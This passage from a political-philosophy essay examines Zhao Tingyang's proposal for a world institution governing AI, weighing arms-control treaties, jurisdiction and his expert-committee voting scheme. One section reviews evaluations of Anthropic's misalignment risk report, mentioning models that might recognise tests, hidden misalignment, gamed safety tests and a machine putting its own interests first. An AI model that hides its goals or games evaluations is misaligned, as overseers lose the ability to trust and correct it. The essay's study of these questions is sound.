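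A world sovereign probably would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. It would have needed inspectors to find the laboratories and then some way to force a nuclear superpower to close them. Without inspectors, it would have known no more than the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did. Inspectors might at least have warned other states, even if no world sovereign existed.

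### How AI compares

Advanced AI resembles a different treaty on each point:

| Technology | Producers | Substitutes | Inspection | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | A few large companies | Good and affordable | Air samples reveal emissions | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Few states with the materials | Protection by an ally | Feasible at large plants | Large |
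| Biological weapons | Many possible laboratories | Other weapons | None under the convention | Uncertain |
| Most advanced AI | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Less powerful AI | Feasible at large data centres | Possibly decisive |

The strongest point in favor of a treaty is that few companies can train the most capable AI models, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research leading towards superintelligence, while people keep the AI applications they already have. The proposal involves no world sovereign. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they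 say that the political will doesn't yet exist.

The comparison with CFCs fails because CFCs could be replaced. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. Less powerful AI can do much of what people want from AI, but it can't replace superintelligence for a government that wants to use it to dominate its rivals. Zhao would reply that no government could gain such dominance, because the machine would dominate its owner. He may be right, but a treaty has to hold even when some governments disagree with him.

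Inspection is possible in principle because training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features built into the chips to programmes for whistleblowers. If several were used at once, a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

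Like biology, AI could also become hard to control. A finished model is a computer file that a thief can copy, and better training methods could let smaller groups do what now takes a huge data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their agreement. A treaty might therefore work while there are few producers but become much harder to enforce later.

The possible gain from cheating is the strongest point in Zhao's favour. If a state believes that a short lead would give it permanent superiority, even a good chance of detection may not deter it, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Detection also has to come early. Five years of illegal CFC production only slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but illegal AI development over the same period could decide which state gains permanent superiority.

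Trust between the main producers is also low. Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* summarizes a conversation between Xue Lan, Tang Shiqi and Song Guoyou on the theory page of the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. The scholars saw very little room at present for a grand bargain between the great powers, because of the stage the technology had reached and because competition had eroded trust. This supports Zhao's view of how states behave, but it is a judgement about the present. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, despite trusting each other very little, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

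### When one government controls a discovery

A hypothetical case from cryptography shows what happens without an international agreement. Cryptography uses codes to protect information such as bank payments and private messages. Suppose that an AI company's model finds a weakness in a code used worldwide. The company tells its own government, which asks it to pause the research and share the finding only with a small official team.

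This would be far from a species-level risk, but it illustrates Zhao's complaint about politics that starts from national interests. People in other countries would depend on the same code but have no say in what happened to the finding. The government might also have mixed motives, since some intelligence agencies both protect their own country's communications and break into foreign ones. Such agencies could benefit from a weakness that others don't know about.

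National control also has a practical limit. If researchers elsewhere found the same weakness, a pause in one country would only delay the people working on a repair.

That limit supports Zhao's claim that a rule for one country isn't enough. It gives less support to a world sovereign, because the most urgent task would be to repair the weakness in the code before attackers could exploit it. An agreement on whom to warn, and when, could help. A world institution would face the same choice as the national government, since warning every government at once would also warn those that wanted to use the weakness.

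### Do treaties last only while they suit the strong?

Zhao's best reply to the treaty cases is that a treaty lasts only while it suits the strongest states. He comes close to saying this in the 2009 article, which argues that "a superpower can easily invalidate" an organization like the UN. In his 2024 interview, he adds that diplomatic crisis management only postpones crises. On this view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required very little of powerful states, so its success is no evidence that a treaty could govern a technology they badly want.

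The history of arms control is good evidence for the Tianxia argument that competing states could not govern such technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Thirty years later the United States wanted more of these defences, so it gave the required six months' notice and left the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the five nuclear powers it recognizes still have their weapons, though all five promised in it to pursue disarmament. Powerful states also choose how to enforce the rules against others. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The next day Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began bombing Iran, and the United States joined in nine days later.

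But the reply is too simple. North Korea was poor and isolated when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so weak states can break treaties too. Strong states sometimes keep to rules that limit them, because they gain more from everyone else's restraint. A treaty can also change their interests. Once chemical companies had built factories for CFC substitutes, they had little reason to want CFCs back.

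The reply is also a problem for Zhao's own institution, because if states are too selfish to keep a treaty on AI, they are unlikely to hand over final authority over it. By Zhao's account, the Zhou order decayed because its centre couldn't restrain its most ambitious members, and a world institution would also need the strongest states to cooperate. Zarrow thinks it naive to expect states, as we know them, to bring about the change Zhao wants.

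In Berlin, Zhao discussed Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which raises the possibility of a universe of civilizations without morality. He said that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and that human beings are lucky that they all are. Treaties depend on a similar weakness, because each state has something to fear from the others. A state that controlled a superintelligence might have nothing left to fear. It could then ignore a world constitution as easily as a treaty, so either arrangement would have to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

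A sovereign would still have some advantages over an ordinary treaty. It could refuse to let a member withdraw, overrule a single holdout, and tighten the rules without waiting for every parliament to agree. These powers matter most where one defector could endanger everyone and there would be no time to renegotiate. States could create some of them by treaty, as they did when they let a majority tighten the limits on CFCs. For AI, they could start with inspection and a ban on sudden withdrawal, and keep the rest of their sovereignty.

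## What powers would the world institution hold, and what would states keep?

Zhao would give the world institution final authority over matters that affect all of humanity and leave each state in charge of its domestic affairs. He lists these global matters, including AI, but doesn't explain what the institution could do about each one, or who would decide matters that are both domestic and global, such as the training of an advanced AI system.

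### A second layer above the states

Zhao described the design most fully in Berlin, in reply to Robin Celikates, a philosopher at the Free University. As Zhao and colleagues record, he expects the future world to have two political layers, with a tianxia system added above the present system of states. A world constitution would establish the upper layer and its institutions. States would keep the right to rule on domestic matters.

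According to Zarrow, world sovereignty would limit the powers of states. If a state's law conflicted with a world rule on nuclear weapons, the world rule would presumably override it, because otherwise world sovereignty would not be binding.

Federations already have two layers of government over the same territory. In the United States, the federal government conducts foreign policy while the states run most of the police. The European Union is a closer comparison, because its members remain sovereign countries. They have given the Union sole control over tariffs, and those that use the euro have given it control over monetary policy too.

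Zhao doesn't treat the EU as a model. He told the Berlin meeting that it slightly resembles the loose alliance of Chinese domains that came before the Zhou order, and that the force holding it together is too weak. But EU treaties specify which decisions belong to the Union in each policy area, and Zhao has written nothing comparable for his world constitution. Zarrow complains that Zhao says little about what a tianxia system would look like.

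### Which matters belong to the world?

In Berlin, Zhao listed world peace, clashes between civilizations, nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, AI, gene technology, the internet, global finance, and human duties and rights. He left the list open to any other problem of world scale. Pandemics, which he mentioned to Hanafi, would presumably qualify. In his 2024 interview, he also said that the problems of human-AI cooperation and the security of global systems will matter more in future than regional power struggles.

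Zhao lists subjects for the world institution to govern, but not the powers it would have over them. The US Constitution, by contrast, gives Congress specific financial powers, such as coining money, borrowing and collecting taxes. A world institution responsible for AI might only collect reports of accidents, or it might inspect data centres and ban whole types of system. Zhao's list is compatible with any of these, although a ban would take far more power from states than a reporting rule.

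Zhao comes closest to naming a power in his 2022 book on AI, where he says an important use of the tianxia system would be to restrict "any high-risk behaviors" through global authority. This goes well beyond giving advice, but "any" is too broad, because it would include reckless bank lending and building a town on a flood plain. Zhao's argument against gambling with human existence supports a narrower power, limited to conduct that could cause a species-level catastrophe.

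Most subjects on the list also have a domestic side, as these examples show:

| Matter on Zhao's list | Part that affects everyone | Part that looks domestic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Building a bomb | Choosing where to put a nuclear power station |
| Climate change | The world's total emissions | Choosing between a carbon tax and a ban on coal |
| AI | Training a system that nobody can control | Using software to schedule hospital appointments |
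| Gene technology | Designing a pathogen | Paying for a patient's gene therapy |
| Global finance | A banking collapse that spreads abroad | Setting income tax |

Zhao might not leave even the last of these entirely to states. In the 2024 interview, he says the world system will require a single currency and a single world tax rate. He credits the tax to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose rate he considers too high. He also expects significant changes in countries' political systems. A government that had to use a world currency could no longer set its own interest rates and would lose one of its main ways of managing the economy.

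Enforcing human rights could involve the institution even more deeply in domestic affairs. Zhao proposes "prepaid" rights, which everyone receives in full at birth. Anyone who violates another person's right forfeits their own corresponding right. He objects to a seven-year sentence for murder because he thinks it treats a life as worth seven years in prison. If the world institution enforced this view of rights, it might have to review sentences from national courts, which most governments would consider a domestic matter.

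### What Zhao says it is not

Zhao denies that he wants a world state. Zarrow compares him with Kang Youwei, a Chinese reformer who wrote a plan for a united world around the turn of the twentieth century. Kang wanted to abolish states, along with the boundaries of class, race and gender. Zarrow suggests that Kang's scheme may be more logical, since a world without nations has no rivals to its central authority. Zhao would keep states, and a powerful one could become a rival to the world institution.

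His denial that the institution would be a world state is convincing if a world state means one that replaces all other states. But an institution with final authority over weapons, energy, money and rights would have more power than many federal governments, whatever it is called.

Zhao also rejects a union of world citizens. He regards the world citizen as a fiction, because there can be no citizens of a world that doesn't yet exist politically. People would keep their local identities. Zhao wants them to vote on world matters, but he doesn't say whether someone harmed by a world decision could complain directly or would have to go through their own government. In the EU, citizens of member countries are also citizens of the Union, and they can vote for its parliament and challenge some of its decisions in court.

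The tianxia system doesn't depend on common beliefs, but Zhao wants one shared ethical rule, a revised Golden Rule. Under the traditional rule, as he gives it, people shouldn't do to others what they wouldn't want done to themselves. Zhao thinks this lets one side decide what is good for both, so under his version people shouldn't do to others what those others wouldn't want.

The revised rule gives a good reason to treat dangerous AI as a world matter, because people abroad may not want to bear the risk. But the same reasoning would cover a country's marriage laws or its religion, which people abroad may dislike. Because the rule doesn't distinguish between dislike and harm, it can't show where world sovereignty should stop.

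A stronger United Nations wouldn't satisfy Zhao either. He thinks the world needs rebuilding, and that rearranging the old parts won't be enough.

### A network without a single centre

In the 2024 interview, Zhao says he has taken the hierarchy out of the ancient idea, leaving a system with endless networks and no single centre. He told the Berlin meeting that this system would define its political units by their relations with each other. It would differ from the Zhou order, which he described there as a network with a world centre. His 2009 article sounds more centralized, because in it he writes that a world with a political identity is impossible unless it is "organized and controlled by a worldwide institution".

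He doesn't explain how the network would operate. It might consist of separate bodies for separate problems, with one inspecting AI data centres, another watching for new diseases, and neither in charge of the other. International organizations are already spread out this way: the International Atomic Energy Agency is in Vienna, the World Health Organization in Geneva and the International Monetary Fund in Washington. One advantage is that a government that gained control of one body wouldn't control the rest.

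Final authority is harder to spread out, as the internet shows. Nobody runs the whole internet, and data can take many routes across thousands of networks, but one organization in California, ICANN, coordinates the master list of address endings such as .com and .org. With two competing lists, the same web address could lead to different places.

Zhao's network would have the same difficulty if its health body approved an AI system that designs medicines but its security body prohibited it, fearing that it could also design pathogens. The world institution could do without a capital city or a president, but someone would still have to make the final decision in each dispute.

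### Who decides what counts as a world matter?

Suppose state A licenses a company to train a self-improving AI, one that can do the research needed to build a more capable successor. The data centre is on A's territory and uses A's electricity. The company pays taxes to A, and A's parliament passed the law that allows the licence. In these ways the project is domestic industry, like a steelworks. But if the company lost control of the system, the system could kill people in state B, who had no say in the decision to license it.

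Zhao's principle of internalization of the world is that no state should push harms onto outsiders, which suggests that the licence is a world matter. AI is also on his list, but the list can't sensibly cover every use of AI, and self-improvement comes in degrees. Engineers can use an AI system to write some of its successor's code long before it can do the whole job. A's government might sincerely believe that the company was building a useful programming tool, while B's government sincerely believed that it was building something nobody could control.

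In Berlin, Celikates asked the general question of who would finally define humanity's common interest, and how, since defining it is itself a political act. Zhao answered that his three constitutional concepts are political and don't depend on ethics, and that values are best defined on ontological grounds, which for him means starting from the conditions that allow people to exist together. Zhao's answer is a reason to give B some protection, but it doesn't settle whether A may issue the licence.

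#### If the state decides

A's officials probably know more about the project than anyone else in government, and leaving the decision to them would protect A from foreign meddling. But A wants the tax revenue and a lead over its rivals, so it has a strong reason to call the project domestic.

The United States once reserved a similar right. When it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". This clause, known as the Connally Amendment, let the American government escape a case by declaring the subject domestic. France had a similar clause when it took Norway to the court over the repayment of loans. Because states could use each other's exclusions, Norway invoked France's clause and declared the matter domestic, and in 1957 the court decided that it couldn't hear the case.

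If state A could declare its own AI project a domestic matter, state B could do the same with a project that endangered A. World sovereignty would then apply only when the state concerned agreed to it, which would make it weaker than many treaties.

The company could also move to whichever state defined world matters most narrowly. Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dortmund, told Zhao that companies make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economies, and asked where they would fit in a tianxia system and who would control them. Zhao admitted that he had done little research on companies. His world constitution would have to specify whether the institution could give a company orders directly or only through A's government.

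#### If the world body decides

A world body could stop the project even if A wanted it to continue. The danger is that its authority would have no clear limit, because almost everything a country does has some effect abroad.

American law shows how far this reasoning can stretch. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew for use on his own farm. The court reasoned that although one farmer's wheat made no difference to the national market, many farmers doing the same thing would. That was true, but the same is true of many other private activities.

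A world body could start with the training of self-improving AI and then claim authority over chip factories, because training needs chips. It could then extend that authority to electricity supply and to what universities teach engineers. Each step might have a plausible link to safety. A state would then keep control of its domestic affairs only as long as the world body chose not to take them over.

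#### If a court decides

An independent court would prevent the world institution and the states from judging their own cases, but its judges would need a reasonably precise text to apply. If the constitution defined the institution's powers only as governing matters that affect all humanity, the judges would have to invent most of the boundary between those powers and the states' own.

The boundary between the institution's powers and those that states keep would move over time. In 1923, in a dispute between Britain and France over nationality laws in Tunisia and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice found that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on how international relations develop. As states take on more obligations to each other, fewer matters remain purely domestic.

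A powerful state might also reject the ruling. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that the EU's highest court had exceeded its authority by approving a European Central Bank programme for buying government bonds. No higher court could settle the dispute. The European Commission took legal action against Germany and dropped it after the German government formally affirmed that EU law has priority.

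Speed would be another problem, because a court case can last for years and a company might train an AI system in months. The court would need the power to suspend training while it considered the case. B might then bring a weak complaint just to delay a competitor. For a species-level risk, an unnecessary delay is better than letting dangerous training continue, as long as the court can quickly dismiss complaints without evidence.

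#### A threshold set in advance

A measurable threshold that everyone knew before the project began would be better than letting A, the world body or the court decide alone. The world body would license projects above the threshold, A would license those below it, and the court would hear disputes over which side of it a project fell on.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a threshold of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

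Such a number is quick to apply, but it soon goes out of date because better methods let engineers build equally capable systems with less computing. Someone, perhaps the expert committees in Zhao's voting scheme, would have to keep revising it, and the revisions would gradually move the boundary between the two sovereignties. A would still be better off than if the world body could claim any project it liked, because A would know the rule before issuing the licence.

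### Two revivals of tianxia that ask for less

Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, and Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, have also revived tianxia. Both would limit national sovereignty without putting a world government above states. Xu is concerned with nationalism, China's treatment of its minorities and the danger of war in East Asia. Bai asks what can hold large societies of strangers together and keep the peace between them. Neither applies tianxia to AI in the essays discussed here, but their principles lead to different answers about A's licence.

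Xu developed his version in a 2015 essay, published in English as Xu (2018), in *The New Tianxia*. He describes the old tianxia as three circles around the emperor: the lands he ruled directly, the border regions he ruled through local chiefs, and the foreign countries that paid tribute. Xu would abolish the centre and the ranking, and add the modern principle that nation-states are equal. Their sovereignty would be "not absolute", because a universal civilization would constrain it. By this he means standards of what is good for everyone, which many civilizations could share, rather than one civilization's values spreading to the rest.

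In *Whither Chinese IR?*, Chu (2020) chose to criticise Xu's theory because Xu explicitly tries not to put China first, and found internal tensions in the theory. One tension is clear in the essay, where Xu wants a world without a centre but also calls China a nation that carries the "world spirit" and must take responsibility for the world.

Xu objects to Chinese nationalists who dismiss criticism by saying that a matter concerns China's sovereignty and nobody else may discuss it. By the same standard, A couldn't answer B's worries about the AI project by saying that the data centre was on A's own land. A would owe B reasons that also made sense from B's side. But if A gave bad reasons and carried on anyway, Xu's shared standards would provide no way to stop it.

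Bai (2021), in *Tian Xia*, is more willing to allow force. In his version, people rightly care more about those close to them, so a state may put its own interests first, but it may not completely disregard the well-being of other peoples. He distinguishes civilized states from "barbaric" ones, which he defines as those that treat their own people, and to a lesser extent other peoples, inhumanely. Civilized states would form an alliance and never fight each other. Under his principle that "humane duties override sovereignty", they could intervene in a barbaric state, at first by setting a good example, and by military force only in extreme circumstances.

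This order has outsiders, which Zhao's principle of "no outside" rules out. It would also be hierarchical and replace the UN, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A Confucian New Tianxia Model of National Identity and Global Governance* (2017), the announcement of a lecture by Bai. But states would remain its basis, and Bai (2022) presents his theory as a way to correct the excesses of nation-states without turning to cosmopolitanism. In an essay on climate change and other challenges, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Confucian New Tian Xia Model*, he considers it unrealistic to expect states to surrender their power to a world government. He instead asks "great and civilized powers" to act together as the world's police.

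Under Bai's principle, A's licence would be wrong if A knew that the project might kill people abroad and ignored the danger to them. It is less clear that anyone could act on that judgment. If A were well run and treated its own people humanely, it would count as civilized, and the other civilized states couldn't use force against it. The great powers would also make poor judges, since the leading AI companies are mainly theirs and the government that issued the licence could easily be one of those responsible for enforcement.

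## How would it make decisions?

Zhao would have the world institution decide by a voting scheme he calls smart democracy, in which the people choose what is desirable and expert committees decide what is feasible. Experts could therefore stop a dangerous AI project even if most people wanted it. To do that well, they would need evidence that AI companies hold and a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but Zhao provides for neither.

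Zhao finds two faults in ordinary elections. Choices that make sense for each voter can add up to a bad choice for everyone, and whoever controls the media and online platforms can shape what voters want. He calls the result "publicracy", which looks like democracy but runs on manufactured opinion. *A Feasible Smart Democracy* gives the fullest account of his remedy. The 2021 paper deals with decisions in a single society or state, but he had already recommended the scheme for a future tianxia at the 2019 meeting in Berlin.

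### Jizi's five votes

The scheme comes from a chapter of the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics. In it a sage named Jizi, an uncle of the last Shang king, advises King Wu of Zhou, who has overthrown the Shang. A ruler in doubt about an important matter should consult his own mind, his ministers, the common people and two kinds of divination, one using tortoise shells and the other using plant stalks. Zhao treats these as five votes. Three express what people want, and two express what heaven allows. He draws four rules from the passage:

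| Rule | Human votes in favour | Divinations in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Both | The best choice |
| 2 | Only one | Both | Usable with caution if there is nothing better |
| 3 | Even all three | Only one | Possible at home, too risky abroad |
| 4 | Even all three | Neither | Not feasible |

Under the fourth rule, the two divinations can defeat a unanimous human vote. The rules don't cover some combinations, such as a plan that both divinations favour and every human party opposes.

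Zhao admits that the ancients weren't discussing democracy and that the Zhou never adopted Jizi's plan, but he also makes the passage more democratic than it was. In James Legge's nineteenth-century English version, which the paper's translator, David Ownby, quotes in a note, the third rule covers only the case where the ruler and the tortoise shell favour a plan while the stalks, the ministers and the people oppose it. Action at home will still be "fortunate". A king with one good omen could therefore override everyone else in domestic affairs, which doesn't fit Zhao's claim that the three human votes rule out royal dictatorship.

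### From divination to science

Zhao argues that people in Jizi's time trusted divination much as people now trust science. The diviners were experienced advisers who had to interpret what they saw, so Jizi was in effect giving expertise a decisive role. Zhao therefore replaces the two divinations with two committees of leading scholars, one for science and one for the humanities. Because there is no monarch, he also drops the votes of the ruler and the ministers, leaving one popular vote and two expert votes. He concedes that two committees may be no better than one, and says he keeps both out of respect for Jizi.

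Replacing the tortoise shell and the stalks with two committees makes the results less independent. The cracks in the shell didn't depend on what the ministers had told the diviner, and the stalks gave a separate result, but two committees that read the same company's safety report could both repeat its mistakes.

Zhao's modern rules also lose Jizi's distinction between home and abroad. Zhao and colleagues record a version of the third rule in which a plan with only one favourable divination suits a *controllable* domestic setting. A world with no outside would have no foreign ventures, but people could still contain the effects of only some projects. Experts might reasonably let a doubtful irrigation scheme go ahead and stop an equally doubtful AI system that could copy itself across the internet, but the modern rules treat the two alike.

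### The two-vote ballot

For the popular vote, Zhao would give each person one vote for something and one vote against something. Voters could use both, either or neither. An option's score is the percentage of voters for it minus the percentage against it. He gives this example:

| Option | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 31% | 20% |
| B | 41% | 11% | 30% |

B wins, although more people support A. If two options have the same net score, the one with more supporters wins.

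Zhao argues that people's dislikes often concern their safety or freedom, and that people share these fears more widely than they share desires. A ballot that counts dislikes should therefore push politicians towards plans that few people dislike. This makes sense for technologies that could kill everyone, because a strong objection deserves more attention than mild enthusiasm.

The ballot protects minorities less than Zhao hopes, because when there are only two options, a majority whose members use both their positive and negative votes always wins. Zhao imagines one candidate who would give everybody a gain of N, and another who would give 51% of people N + 1 and the other 49% only N − 1. In an ordinary election, the second candidate wins by 51 to 49. Under Zhao's ballot, if the majority withhold their negative votes because the first candidate does them no harm, the first candidate wins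 with a net score of 49 to 2. But if they use those votes against the first candidate to help their own, the first candidate's score falls to −2 and the second wins.

A different problem arises with three options, because one with little support can win. Suppose one option has 50% for and 48% against, a second has 45% for and 47% against, and a third has 5% for and nobody against. The third wins with a net score of 5, though 95% of voters preferred something else. Zhao might welcome this as a middle way, but the third option may have avoided opposition only because voters had barely heard of it.

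The American philosopher Roger Ames asked Zhao whether a candidate with a negative net score could win. Zhao called this a serious question and said such a win would defeat the purpose of democracy. His rules still allow it, because they set no minimum score.

### A risky AI system in both stages

Suppose that a company wants to train a self-improving AI, and the world's voters have three options. The percentages here are invented:

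| Option | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the training without conditions | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Allow it with inspectors who can stop it | 30% | 8% | 22% |
| Ban it for ten years | 25% | 35% | −10% |

In an ordinary election with one vote each, training without conditions would win. Zhao's ballot selects training under inspection, which few people strongly oppose.

The two committees then discuss the proposal and vote on it separately, again with votes for and against. Zhao doesn't divide the work between them, but the scientists would presumably ask whether inspectors could notice a loss of control in time to stop it. The humanities scholars might ask whether people would still govern themselves if the system worked perfectly. Zhao fears that humans could become the dependents of a kind machine, a concern that a committee of engineers might never raise.

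If both committees approve, the government carries out the decision. If one committee withholds its support, the proposal waits "until conditions are right". If both reject it, the public has to come up with another plan. The committees can't choose the ban themselves, even if every member thinks it necessary, because Zhao gives them no power to decide what people should want.

A delay could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on what the law already allows. Say the science committee finds that inspectors don't yet have the tools to stop the system. If training needs permission, the company has to wait. But if companies may train any system that no rule forbids, the delay holds up the inspectors while the company trains the system without them. Zhao's view that nobody should gamble with human existence implies that such training should need permission, but his scheme doesn't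 include this requirement.

The split between desirable and feasible also doesn't work for risky projects. Suppose every expert agrees that the AI would probably help cure several diseases but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Whether the cures are worth that risk depends on what people value. If the committees decide this, they are choosing for the people. If they judge only feasibility, they have to approve a project that might kill everyone. It would be better for the experts to estimate the risk and for the voters, or a constitution, to set the highest acceptable level.

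### What the rules leave open

What happened to this proposal would depend on which of Zhao's accounts the world adopted. In Berlin in 2019, he described an ordinary majority vote followed by two committees, and didn't say what would happen if they disagreed. The 2021 paper added the negative vote and the rule about delay. In an interview with Hanafi published in 2024, Zhao kept the two-vote ballot but mentioned only one expert body, a "scientific committee". In another interview published that year, he again had a single scientific committee make the final choice, and called the result "a form of democracy combined with elitism".

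A single committee can only decide yes or no, so disagreement between committees can't delay a decision. Zhao also drops the humanities scholars without explaining why. This is a loss for decisions about AI, since many of his own worries about it concern the meaning of work, people's need for each other and self-rule.

None of these accounts settles whether individuals or states would vote in a world ballot. The 2021 paper gives a vote to everyone in the community, which suggests individuals. India and China would then have more than a third of the votes. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. Voting by governments would also bring back the bargaining over national interests that Zhao dislikes in the UN. Voting by individuals fits his theory better, but it would need honest polling in countries whose governments don't hold honest elections.

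Zhao doesn't say who would write the ballot either. In the invented vote, a drafter who wanted unrestricted training could have left out the winning compromise, and the committees couldn't have put it back. The drafter could also split one side's support among several similar options. The people Zhao accuses of manufacturing opinion would have good reason to seek this job. They could also campaign on their own platforms before the vote, though the committees might reject a bad result.

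### Who would choose the experts?

Hanafi, a sociologist at the American University of Beirut, objected that someone has to nominate the experts, and that experts "are often divided along political lines". Zhao agreed that nomination is always a problem and said he had no perfect solution. He would rely on reputation, which he called an obvious social fact, and choose leading scientists who have won major prizes. They would have political leanings, but he hoped they would be honest. He added that reputation might sometimes be misplaced, but "knowledge is certainly better than ignorance".

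Reputation can be used to choose candidates, but not to decide which of them to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun has dismissed such fears. All three would pass Zhao's test, and the vote could then depend on who filled the remaining seats. They also won the prize for making AI work, which is a different skill from judging when it will go wrong.

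The 2021 paper has stricter rules than the interview. Members may not hold important government posts. They must publish their finances, and any unexplained income disqualifies them. These are sensible protections against bribery, but they would not exclude someone who openly draws a salary from an AI company. Many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them or own shares in them. Excluding these people would deprive the institution of much of the expertise it needed, but admitting them would let them judge their own companies. The institution could instead take evidence from company researchers and give votes only to people without a stake in the outcome.

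None of this addresses Hanafi's point about political division. An honest expert who owns no shares may still trust companies more than governments, or fear a rival country more than AI. The committees could at least publish each member's reasons, so that outsiders could see which disagreements were about facts and which were about politics. No selection method can settle whether it is legitimate for such people to have a veto over billions of voters.

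### When the evidence is inside a company

To judge the self-improving AI, even a well-chosen committee would need to find out what the system can do, how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching, and whether the company's safeguards work. METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, has tried to answer such questions about Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

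In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, part of which concerns misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour was very unlikely. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as the models recognizing tests more often than it believed.

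Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

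In Zhao's scheme, the company's experts and METR's would have cast the same vote for different reasons. A committee that reported only the vote would leave out those reasons, which affect whether the approval could extend to a stronger system. If a system is safe because its safeguards work, a stronger one with the same safeguards may be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the approval should end when the company builds something more capable.

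The reviewers also had less access than a world institution would need. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions, but a regulator couldn't accept such terms from a company it regulated.

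Anthropic opened up further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team and gave up any veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Better access didn't remove the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

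Secrecy would be harder to manage in a world institution. Its science committee would presumably include people from rival countries, and the evidence that a system was dangerous might also show companies in those countries how to build one. Zhao's order of voting is also a problem, because the people would vote before the experts had examined the system and might never see the evidence behind a later veto. The committees could instead publish a summary of the risks before the popular vote and keep the technical details secret.

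Experts can also agree about a risk but disagree about whether a rule applies. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. If a world institution required a licence above such a threshold, evaluators and a developer could agree that a system was safe enough but disagree about whether it needed a licence.

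Zhao wants the committees to judge by the highest standards of current knowledge, but those standards are still low for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safe or only taught them to pass the tests. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A committee of famous scientists would have this problem if it voted without publishing its evidence.

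Zhao hopes that advanced AI will improve the committees' knowledge, and he told Hanafi that "super AI" might one day work with human minds. AI already plays a small part in such judgments, since Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can help find gaps in an argument. But a committee that wants to know whether an AI system is hiding something can't simply trust a similar system's answer. Zhao has more reason than most to be cautious about this, because he expects a self-conscious machine to put its own interests first.

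Many honest experts might decide that they don't know. Zhao's ballot handles this badly, because the committees use the same net score as the public. If four members of a 20-person committee voted for the AI project, three voted against it and 13 abstained because the evidence was too weak, the project would pass by one vote. For a species-level risk, the institution could require two thirds of all members to vote in favour, so that an abstention counted against approval. The company would have to produce enough evidence to convince the doubtful members before it could start.

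## How would it enforce its rules without becoming a tyranny?

Zhao wants the world institution to restrict dangerous technology, but says little about how it would stop a state or company that refused to obey. For AI, the institution could enforce many of its rules by controlling computing chips, where the Zhou order used armies. That control would also let it cut off anyone's computing, so it would need checks on its own power that Zhao's design lacks.

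### Custom, altruism or a central power

Luise Müller asked Zhao in Berlin whether cooperation needs a central power, and whether it might begin under one and later continue without it. Zhao replied that stable rules come from custom or strong authority, and that altruism is too rare to replace them.

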